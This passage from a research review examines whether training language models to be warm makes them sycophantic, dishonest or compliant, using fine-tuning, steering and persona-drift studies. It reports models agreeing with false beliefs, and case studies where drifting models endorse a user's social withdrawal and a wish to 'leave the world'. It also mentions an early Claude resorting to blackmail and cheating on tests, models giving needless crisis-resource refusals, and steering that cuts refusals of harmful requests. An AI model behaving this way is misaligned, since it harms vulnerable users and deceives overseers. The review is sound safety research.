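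The average effect of sadness also did not hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap sharply in Qwen 32B and both Llama models but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. When the user was also wrong, sadness changed GPT-4o's gap by only a tenth of a point. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five before the training, so the finding that warm models fail sad users most may not hold for more capable models.

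### Refusals and closeness

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training caused almost no change in how often models refused the openly harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o refused 98.7% before the training and 98.5% after. The largest change was in Llama 70B, which went from 95.4% to 93.5%. Mistral Small refused only about half, with or without the training. If warmth and harmful assistance came from one tendency, the training should have made the models more willing to help with these requests.

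This is evidence against the single-disposition hypothesis, but the training data complicates it. The researchers included refusals so that the models would not unlearn them, and GPT-4o rewrote these warmly too. The models therefore learned from many examples of an assistant refusing kindly, a crude version of the therapists' replies that the researchers propose as training data. The shared-source account predicts that such examples will keep models from becoming more compliant as they become warmer. AdvBench requests are also much blunter than Ruth's request for a note to her clinic.

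A less prominent result suggests that milder forms of caution can change even when refusals of harmful requests do not. Ibrahim and colleagues counted each model's refusals to answer the medical questions. Out of about 14,000 answers, Llama 70B's refusals fell from 633 to 50 after warmth training, and Llama 8B's fell from 708 to 56. Mistral Small and Qwen 32B refused slightly more often after the training. The count relied on stock phrases such as "as an AI", so it would have missed refusals in friendlier words.

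The result for closeness also counts against the hypothesis, at least at first sight. Some users in the experiment made remarks like "There's a comfort in talking with you that I don't have with others". If a model made mistakes to protect a relationship, it should have done worse after such a remark. But on questions without a false belief, closeness did not significantly change the gap, which was 6.9 points with these remarks and 7.43 points for plain questions.

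The table shows that when users who stated a false belief also expressed closeness, the gap widened in all five models, from an average of 8.6 points to 11.1. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison. Anger, happiness, admiration and high stakes had similar effects, with average gaps of 10.0 to 11.6 points, so closeness does not seem to have a special effect. Almost any strong personal remark may make a warm model somewhat more likely to accept a mistake.

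The user in this experiment claims to have a bond with the model, but they have had no earlier conversation in which one could have formed. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a sentence about closeness rather than of rapport, and it provides little evidence about what three months of evenings with Ruth would do.

### What the colder models rule out

Training a model on new data can make it less capable for reasons unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models on broad knowledge and school mathematics. They found little change except in Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so general damage is unlikely to explain the results for the other four models. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, which tend to contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

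The most important control was to train Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were concise, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so they should contain most of any factual errors introduced by the first rewriting. It is therefore unlikely that the choice of conversations or mistakes in the rewritten text caused the warm models' extra errors.

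The cold replies were also more direct, though, and directness may help on questions with one right answer. Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training. The gap between the warm and cold versions may therefore reflect both warmth lowering accuracy and directness raising it. Separating the two effects would take a third version with an ordinary tone, which the study lacks. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o, so that model may have changed less than the warm one.

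They also tried instructing models to be warm instead of training them to be. Qwen 32B became 4 points less accurate on plain questions and 9 points less accurate when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B became 4 points more accurate on plain questions and lost accuracy mainly when the user was both wrong and upset. At least some models can evidently answer accurately in a warm style.

### Training on the same conversations without the warmth

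Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a version with an ordinary tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The ordinary-tone version kept the original replies, and the warm version used the warmth instructions from the earlier study.

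In a third version, called adaptive, the tone depended on the kind of message. Factual and technical questions got direct replies, questionable claims got firm ones, and medical, legal and safety matters got professional ones. Only emotional or personal messages got warm replies.

The table gives results before and after each kind of training. The factual score is the average of scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which both studies used. The safety score is the share of replies to potentially harmful prompts that an AI judge considered safe. All scores are percentages except empathy, which an AI judge rated from 1 to 5 on counselling questions.

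| Test | Model | Before | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama | 66 | 62 | 60 | 63 |
| Factual | Qwen | 67 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Factual | DeepSeek | 63 | 54 | 58 | 55 |
| Belief honesty | Llama | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 |
| Belief honesty | Qwen | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 |
| Belief honesty | DeepSeek | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 |
| Safety | Llama | 81 | 84 | 79 | 87 |
| Safety | Qwen | 93 | 87 | 89 | 87 |
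| Safety | DeepSeek | 90 | 89 | 86 | 92 |
| Empathy | Llama | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
| Empathy | Qwen | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Empathy | DeepSeek | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |

On average, the models lost 6.3 points on the factual tests after no-tone training, 5.9 after warm training and 5.8 after adaptive training. All three losses are close to the 7.43-point loss in the earlier study, although only one version was warm throughout. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which are long and varied conversations, and the tests, which are single questions.

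Their control shows that training on the conversations alone can make a model less accurate. So if a model becomes warmer and less accurate after training on warm conversations, the warmth need not be the cause. But the control does not show that this happened in the earlier study, where cold training used the same conversations and did little or no harm. That would be surprising if the conversations were the only cause.

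Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, so their models had more opportunity to lose knowledge from earlier training. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, where a warm style can do little to make the answers vague. In the earlier study, most warm models kept their scores on a multiple-choice test but lost accuracy when they wrote free-text answers. The obvious next experiment is to train models on the original 1,617 conversations with their tone unchanged, then test them on the same free-text questions.

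The newer study also could not have detected much of an increase in sycophancy, because the three models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time on its opinion test before any extra training.

The safety scores are more informative about harmful assistance. On a test of 700 prompts, warm-trained Llama and DeepSeek scored 5 and 3 points below their no-tone versions, while warm-trained Qwen scored 2 points above its own. These differences are small, and together with the AdvBench results they suggest that making a model warmer has little consistent effect on whether it complies with a harmful request in a single message.

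### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues next tried to remove the mismatch between training and testing. They collected 4,803 examples from datasets that resembled their tests, including mathematics, medicine, safety and mental-health counselling. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and the other with the adaptive tones. This time, no model trained on the warm replies lost more than 3 points on any of the three factual tests.

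The safety results varied by model. Warm training raised Llama's safety score by 6 points but lowered Qwen's by 4 and DeepSeek's by 1. Adaptive training, which teaches a model to suit its tone to the task, raised Llama's score by 8 points but lowered Qwen's by 8 and DeepSeek's by 3.

Belief honesty is where the paper's title looks too confident. This test compares what a model treats as true when asked neutrally with what it writes under pressure. One item, for example, asks for a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. A model that knows the landing was real but writes as though it were fake counts as dishonest. Even with training data that matched the tests, warm training reduced honesty in all three models:

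| Model | Before | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

These losses matter more for the hypothesis than wrong trivia answers. A model that writes the hoax article goes along with a request despite having knowledge that counts against it, which is closer to writing Ruth's cancellation note than to getting a date wrong.

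It is still unclear how much of the loss comes from warmth. The warm and adaptive versions answered the same user messages, so the difference between them must come from the replies. But the adaptive replies included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which may have taught honesty directly. This comparison also had no version with an ordinary tone. The earlier comparison did, and its warm models were more honest than the ordinary-tone models in all three families. The test has only 125 items, so Qwen's 9-point loss is about 11 answers.

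Another possibility is that the second round did less damage to factual accuracy because it added less warmth than the first. On the counselling questions, the first round of warm training raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. The second round raised them by 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39. The researchers considered this test too narrow, so they also trained their own empathy evaluators. These evaluators and two AI judges ranked the warm models above both the original and adaptive models in 17 of 18 comparisons. So the second round did make the models warmer, but perhaps by less than the first.

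Adaptive training appeals to developers because they don't have to choose one tone for every conversation. But a single message can call for several tones. Ruth's message is emotional, so it would get a warm reply. It also concerns medical treatment, which calls for a professional tone, and contains a doubtful claim about her friends, which calls for a firm one. Shi and colleagues assigned one tone to each source dataset in this experiment, and they acknowledge that real messages often mix these needs.

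### Warm instructions and distressed users

The effects of warm instructions also differed between models. Shi and colleagues compared the earlier study's warmth prompt with a plain prompt. In GPT-4o mini, the warmth prompt lowered the TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, but raised the safety score from 77% to 85% and belief honesty from 12% to 44%. In Llama, it barely changed the safety score and lowered belief honesty from 50% to 38%.

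If one tendency produced both warmth and compliance, a prompt that increased warmth should have increased compliance in both models. A different prompt, which asked for warmth but put accuracy first, raised honesty to 66% in GPT-4o mini and 85% in Llama, and both models scored slightly higher for empathy than with the plain prompt. At least on this test, developers can use one prompt to make a model more honest and slightly warmer.

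Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their test questions. They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the versions produced by the second round of warm and adaptive training. Belief honesty improved by 5 to 24 points in all six cases. This seems to conflict with the finding that sadness made several warm models less accurate.

This may be because the two tests reward different things. A model that comforts a distressed user instead of writing the hoax article they requested avoids being dishonest. The gains were larger when the emotional remark came after the request, which fits this explanation. The original Llama sometimes responded to emotional medical questions by offering crisis resources instead of an answer, and its score on a test of medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. A user's distress can therefore make a model more cautious, sometimes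 unhelpfully so, as well as more agreeable.

### Rewarding empathy directly

All the training so far used example replies. Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, which is closer to how commercial developers shape an assistant's manner. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters replied to people describing emotional situations, and another model gave each reply three empathy scores, for understanding the user's point of view, expressing warmth, and meeting the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores with a length penalty and a smaller term for general quality.

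After 500 training steps, the empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Belief honesty fell from 26% to 20%, and TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29%. The safety score stayed at 92%, and agreement with users' opinions, already above 96%, rose by half a percentage point.

Shapira and colleagues' theorem allows for this pattern, in which rewarding one trait changes others that tend to occur with it. Rewarding empathy seems to have made the model somewhat less honest but no more compliant with harmful requests. The evidence is thin, though. The experiment had one model and one training run, and the drop in honesty amounts to seven or eight answers. There was also no second run that rewarded something unrelated to empathy, so any reinforcement learning on these conversations might have had the same effect.

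### Agreeable characters

Researchers can also vary warmth by asking a model to play different people. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* did this with 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters and 275 invented characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first filled in a 40-item questionnaire as each character, which measured agreeableness through trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The model then responded as each character to 4,950 opinions, typically followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?"

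In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with correlations ranging from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In these nine models, the more agreeable half of the characters scored 0.46 to 1.28 standard deviations higher on agreement with the user than the less agreeable half. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, which its results do not support. Of the other four models, one agreed with everything and three showed a negative correlation.

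Llama's difference of 1.12 standard deviations corresponds to roughly 9 percentage points of agreement, and OLMo 3's difference of 1.28 to about 6. Effects near or above one standard deviation are conventionally considered large, but these are large partly because the characters differed so little from each other.

More surprisingly, all nine models with a positive correlation agreed with the user less on average when playing a character than when answering as the plain assistant. Llama agreed with 36% of the opinions as the plain assistant but with only about 5% on average as a character. Nearly all of its 275 characters, including very agreeable ones, were less sycophantic than the assistant. Most of the assistant's agreement must therefore come from something other than the agreeableness that the questionnaire measures.

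The study shows that these models have learned to associate agreeable people with agreement, which supports the shared-source account. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because the questionnaire's cooperation items measure how much a character avoids conflict. A character who avoids conflict will agree more often almost by definition, and the reported correlations do not separate cooperation from sympathy. The scoring also relied on keywords, so it may have missed agreement or disagreement phrased in an unusual way.

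### From single questions to Ruth's conversation

None of these experiments measured whether a warmer model is more likely to endorse a self-destructive plan over many turns. The warmth experiments used single questions, and the role-playing study tested reactions to single opinions. Shi and colleagues used a safety test that includes self-harm among its 14 categories of harm, but they report only one combined score. The closest result comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who briefly mention early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

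*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) comes closer in its design. It uses 38 scripted seven-turn conversations about problems such as depression, bereavement, loneliness and suicide risk. The emotional weight grows with every turn, and in the sixth the user says something like "this feels different from talking to people". An AI judge scores each reply for warmth, whether it commits the assistant to a personal bond, and whether it claims a role for the assistant. These scores could show a model encouraging dependence, but they don't measure whether it supports a plan to stop treatment.

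The missing experiment would run Ruth's conversation with warm, cold and no-tone versions of one model and score separately whether each accepts her account of her friends, praises her decision and writes the cancellation note. It would also need a second conversation in which stopping treatment is reasonable, perhaps because her doctor has recommended it. Comparing the two would help show whether warmth makes the model endorse harmful plans in particular or support whatever the user has decided.

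## Whether warmth and agreement share a direction inside the model

If training a model to be warmer also makes it more agreeable, warmth and agreement may share a direction inside the model, or the training may have changed two separate things. Researchers can examine the model's activations to tell which. They have mostly found separate directions for agreement and praise, but also broader emotional directions that change tone and agreement together.

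### How researchers find a direction and test it

Researchers calculate a behaviour's direction from the activations of one of the model's layers, which process text in sequence:

direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Steering then adds a multiple of that direction:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

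A high similarity does not prove a single cause, because the subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose a model represents warmth and agreement separately, at right angles, and that 80% of the warm replies in a dataset agree with the user but only 20% of the cold ones do. The "warmth" direction then contains one unit of warmth and 0.6 units of agreement. If 80% of agreeing replies and 20% of disagreeing ones are warm, the "agreement" direction contains one unit of agreement and 0.6 units of warmth. The similarity between the two directions is 0.88, even though the model represents the traits separately.

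Steering does not separate the two traits, because adding a "warmth" direction that is mixed with agreement would also make the model more agreeable. The examples used to find the direction have to vary one trait while holding the other fixed.

Low similarity between two directions does not prove separate causes either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers steered models with directions for critical roles, which they had not extracted from examples of sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, report that such directions achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a direction built for that purpose did, despite being largely dissimilar to it.

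Aamir and Bin Adil's own experiment shows how easily researchers can find a spurious direction. They looked for one that separates cases where a small model abandons a correct answer under pushback from cases where it keeps it. With 52 examples and 1,536 numbers per activation, they found a direction that ranked an abandoned answer above a kept one 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. On questions they had left out, the figure was 53%. More data raised that only to 58%, and the result for a second model was 55%. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back at all, so it can find a direction when a clear one exists.

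### Separating agreement from praise

The best evidence for separate directions comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual questions in which the user first claims an answer. They independently varied whether the claim was true and whether the reply contained lavish praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, which ruled out ignorance as a reason for agreeing with a false claim.

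In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones had almost the same direction (similarity 0.99). The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The early layers seem to encode only whether a reply agrees, and later layers also encode whether the claim it agrees with is false. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 in every layer. The pattern was similar in four other models of up to 70 billion parameters.

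Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models on questions they had not used to find the directions. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
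| Qwen3 4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | True agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Most of the side effects are tiny. The exception is in Llama, where steering praise changed agreement by 7.9 points, about as much as steering along the agreement directions did. Praise rose far more, so the two are still distinct in Llama, but steering one strongly enough also changes the other.

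The separation was less clear in harder tests. On questions about common misconceptions, steering Qwen3-30B along the false-agreement direction changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering along the same direction made the model stop objecting about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the true-agreement direction had almost no effect. Steering along either direction made the model reverse its position slightly more often, by similar amounts.

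These results rule out a single mechanism for all sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence about warmth. Praise such as "You are brilliant" rates the user, whereas a warm reply to Ruth might only acknowledge that her evenings are long. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test emotional validation or acceptance of a user's premise, which would be closer to her case.

Arithmetic and simple facts are also subjects on which models rarely flatter users. The group's later benchmark, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), measures praise against the quality of the user's work and the ability expected of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but only 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. Praise and agreement could therefore be separate on arithmetic but still occur together when someone describes a quarrel with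 friends.

Whether two behaviours share a direction also depends on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. The directions for the two had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, either direction could change both behaviours about equally well. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. A finding about warmth in one model may therefore not hold in another.

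### The one direct comparison of warmth and sycophancy

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, extracted a direction for warmth itself. They had AI models answer the same prompts in tones ranging from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts, the recommendation, the degree of agreement and any refusal unchanged. The invented example lacked this kind of matched data. They derived the warmth direction from the coldest and warmest replies, and the sycophancy direction from an existing set of questions in which the user states an opinion.

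They then steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a small, old model, and measured how often it preferred the sycophantic answer to the alternative and the very warm reply to the very cold one.

| Steering | Preferred the sycophantic answer | Preferred the warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
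| The same, after separating the directions | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering the model to be less sycophantic cut warmth by 35 points. The model then chose the cold reply nearly three times out of four, so the steering had not just made its choices random. This is good evidence that sycophancy and warmth are linked in this model.

Ogasawara and colleagues found that adding warmth did not make the model more sycophantic, but this is weak evidence because the model already chose the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the steering raised warmth by only 4.5 points. Reducing warmth would have been a better test, since sycophancy had plenty of room to fall, but they do not report trying this.

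The last row of the table shows how much of the link comes from overlap between the directions. The researchers transformed the activations so that moving along one direction didn't change the model's position on the other. Warmth recovered from 30% to 43% with no increase in sycophancy, but remained well below its starting level of 61.5%.

When the model became less sycophantic, it also became less warm. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that high sycophancy and low warmth overlap inside the model in a way their method cannot remove, but with that overlap, reducing sycophancy would be expected to make the model warmer. Their other suggestion, that some examples carried both traits despite the instructions, is more plausible. They checked the warmth data automatically and did not read every reply, so they could have missed such examples.

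### Emotion vectors in Claude

The clearest evidence for a link in a commercial assistant comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who feel that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. This gave one direction, or "emotion vector", per word.

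Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that steering Claude towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and that suppressing these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher. It doesn't give the size of the effect. The finding agrees with the Llama 2 result, in which suppressing sycophancy, rather than pleasant emotions, also made the model less warm.

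The shared-source account explains this well. According to Anthropic, the model learns its emotion vectors in pre-training, and assistant training then changes when they activate. Loving characters in human stories often defer to the people they love, so a vector extracted from such stories may encode some deference as well as affection.

Another result in the same paper is evidence that affection doesn't have to bring agreement. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude eight messages and measured the "loving" vector at the end of each message and again just before the reply. It rose substantially in all eight cases. One user was ignoring chest pains, another had put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and a third planned to drive all night after 24 hours without sleep. Claude began all three replies by raising concerns or warning of the danger. The sample is tiny, but it shows that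 the vector can be active while Claude disagrees. Pushing the vector above its normal level may have a different effect.

Steering towards the "calm" vector reduced how often an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario and how often Claude cheated on impossible programming tasks. But it also encouraged sycophancy, so developers cannot assume that steering towards it will improve behaviour overall.

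Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the text at hand, not a lasting mood, though the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that the vectors affect Claude's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that characterise emotion in living things. So affection would not accumulate in the "loving" vector over three months of conversations with Ruth. Any effect of rapport would have to come from text that the model can still read.

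### Refusal and self-harm

No published study appears to compare a warmth direction with a direction for endorsing self-harm or for refusal. The closest is *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which examined valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The researchers extracted directions for 27 emotions from labelled text, then found the combinations of these directions that best matched the model's own ratings of valence and arousal.

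In Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate increase in arousal lowered refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5% and raised agreement with users' political opinions from 78% to 84%. An equal decrease raised refusals to 93.5% and lowered agreement to 61%. Random directions had little effect on either. So one direction can control both sycophancy and willingness to help with harmful requests, roughly as the single-disposition hypothesis predicts, but this direction represents intensity rather than warmth.

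Valence is closer to warmth, and its effects were less consistent. Making Llama's emotional tone more negative cut agreement on political questions from 78% to 47%. But on questions about language research, shifting the tone in either direction reduced agreement, and making it more positive reduced it more. This conflicts with the results for Claude. The finding on arousal also seems to conflict with them, because calm is a low-intensity emotion and yet made Claude more sycophantic. Perhaps the pleasantness of calm outweighs its low intensity in Claude, or perhaps the two models differ.

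Sun and colleagues offer an explanation based on a reply's opening words rather than anything like a wish to please. About 77% of Llama's refusals began with "I can't", while compliant replies often began with words such as "Here" or "Yes". When the researchers stopped the model from updating the probabilities of 21 such words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any emotional steering. Emotional steering changes how likely these words are, and a reply that opens with "Here" will usually go on to help. Agreement and harmful assistance could rise together because both depend on similar opening words.

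None of this tests Ruth's request for a note cancelling an appointment, which isn't harmful and doesn't sound harmful. The questions in the refusal benchmarks are either openly harmful or sound harmful but aren't.

### Building sycophancy from personality traits

Another approach treats sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed five such mixtures using HEXACO, a personality model that divides six broad traits into narrower ones. One mixture adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, to produce someone who agrees to keep the peace. Another adds flexibility and liveliness and subtracts fairness, which should produce a flatterer who wants something in return.

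Their first results did not confirm the recipes, which they left for later experiments to test. In four small models, they compared a sycophancy direction with directions for the six broad traits and found it most similar to extraversion. It had little or no similarity to emotionality, although three of the recipes include a component of that trait. It was also related to honesty-humility. The paper attributes this relationship to narrower traits such as modesty, yet one of the recipes subtracts modesty.

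Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, reduced the list to three forms, harmony-seeking (which they describe as driven by warmth), ingratiating and conflict-avoidant. They gave Gemma 2 a persona prompt for each form, plus a neutral one, and ran all four on 948 situations involving social pressure.

Several predictions held. The three forms of sycophancy (ingratiation, harmony-seeking and conflict avoidance) had distinct activation patterns, even though an AI judge identified the form from the reply only 57.8% of the time. As predicted, the conflict-avoidant pattern was closest to the neutral one and the ingratiating pattern stood apart from the others. The three shared one dominant sycophancy direction and differed in smaller ways. Adding a form's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for ingratiation and 86% for harmony-seeking, but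 only 40% for conflict avoidance.

However, removing those directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7% of the possible effect, so although they can produce the behaviour, they are not necessary for it. The forms also used largely the same attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, though harmony-seeking alone had some specialised heads.

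Different persona prompts will leave different traces in the activations whatever the model does with them, so the separation between the forms is less impressive than it sounds. A version without personas partly addresses this problem. In that version, a simple classifier could tell apart the patterns produced by situational pressure alone 96.7% of the time, and classifiers carried over between the two versions with up to 81.7% accuracy after a correction. The study still cannot show that warmth causes agreement, because the harmony-seeking form combined the two from the start.

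### How separate behaviours can move together

The findings are easier to reconcile if we picture praise and agreement as two axes at right angles. Vennemeyer and colleagues showed that a model can move along either axis alone. A "loving" direction might run diagonally between them, so that moving along it increases both. A researcher who had only the diagonal direction would then see praise and agreement rise together, even though the two axes are separate.

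Vennemeyer and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as though it were one behaviour. A direction averaged over examples of several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each, so steering along it can change them all. Such a broad direction might correspond to an emotional state or to the Assistant Axis, which measures how far a model has moved from its trained character.

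These results fit the shared-source account better than the single-disposition hypothesis. Claude's "loving" vector rises before a warning about chest pains, and separating the warmth and agreement directions in Llama 2 restored some of the warmth the model had lost, though less than half. Neither should happen if one tendency produced both warmth and agreement. Suppressing agreement in Llama 2 to stop it endorsing Ruth's plan would probably also have made its reply to her colder.

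## How models drift in emotional conversations

Ordinary conversation shifts a model's activations, as deliberate steering does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how far three open models moved from their usual assistant character during conversations. The models moved furthest in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The study is the main evidence that persona drift causes harmful compliance, and two of its results fit poorly with the single-disposition hypothesis.

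### Measuring distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, ranging from editors and lawyers to ghosts and oracles. For each role, they combined five instructions, such as one to act as a programmer who loves debugging, with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies from each model. Another AI model judged whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all in each reply. The researchers then averaged the activations in the model's middle layer over the replies in which it played the role. They also had each model answer the same questions as its ordinary self.

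The axis is the difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across fully played roles

A reply's position is how far its activations extend along this direction, so a high position means the model is close to its usual character.

To check that the Assistant Axis is important in these models, Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most without using the default assistant. In all three models, the leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant sat almost at the consultants' end. The leading direction's similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer. These models' characters seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

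Steering along the axis changed the models' personas as expected. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering made the models' replies mystical and theatrical.

### Which conversations cause drift

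To see whether drift happens without steering, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They invented five users for each domain and gave each user 20 topics. One of the users with emotional problems was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote late at night, when the student's therapist wasn't available. Three frontier models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users.

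The target models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations. They drifted far from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted more in the philosophical conversations than in the therapy-like ones. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because some users wanted a particular creative voice.

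Lu and colleagues then grouped the users' messages by meaning. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models in character. Painful personal disclosures made them drift out of character, as did demands that the model describe its own experience and requests to write in a specific author's voice. Some causes of drift are therefore unrelated to affection or a wish to comfort someone.

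### From drift to harm

A model that leaves its assistant character may take up a harmless one. To find out how often harm follows, Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations by giving the model one of the 275 roles and an innocuous question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harm. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, harm depended heavily on the character. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

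This experiment used assigned roles and blunt requests for help with crimes, so the correlation may not hold for someone like Ruth. The evidence on emotional conversations is a handful of case studies. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone. Qwen gradually drifted from its assistant persona and presented itself as the one listener who would always be there. It supported the user's plan to withdraw from society, promised to stay "forever" when the user gave up talking to other people, and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

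In another conversation, Llama at first responded cautiously to a user who was growing attached to it. Later it claimed that it had never met anyone like them, and when the user wrote that they wanted to leave the world behind, it endorsed the wish. In a third conversation, which had no such intimacy, Qwen drifted while discussing AI consciousness. It told a user whose family was worried about them that they weren't losing touch with reality.

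### Holding the model in place

These cases show drift and harm occurring together, but the same messages could have caused both independently. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. Unlike steering, capping changes only the activations that have fallen below a set position:

new activation = old activation − v × min(p − τ, 0)

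Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, p is the activation's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. (The "cap" is really a floor.)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is its position on the axis, the second is everything else, and the floor τ is 5. For an activation of (2, 7), the first number minus τ is −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 from the first number raises it to 5, which gives (5, 7). An activation of (8, 7) is already above the floor, so the formula subtracts nothing. The second number stays the same in both cases, which is why capping can leave most of the model's behavior unchanged.

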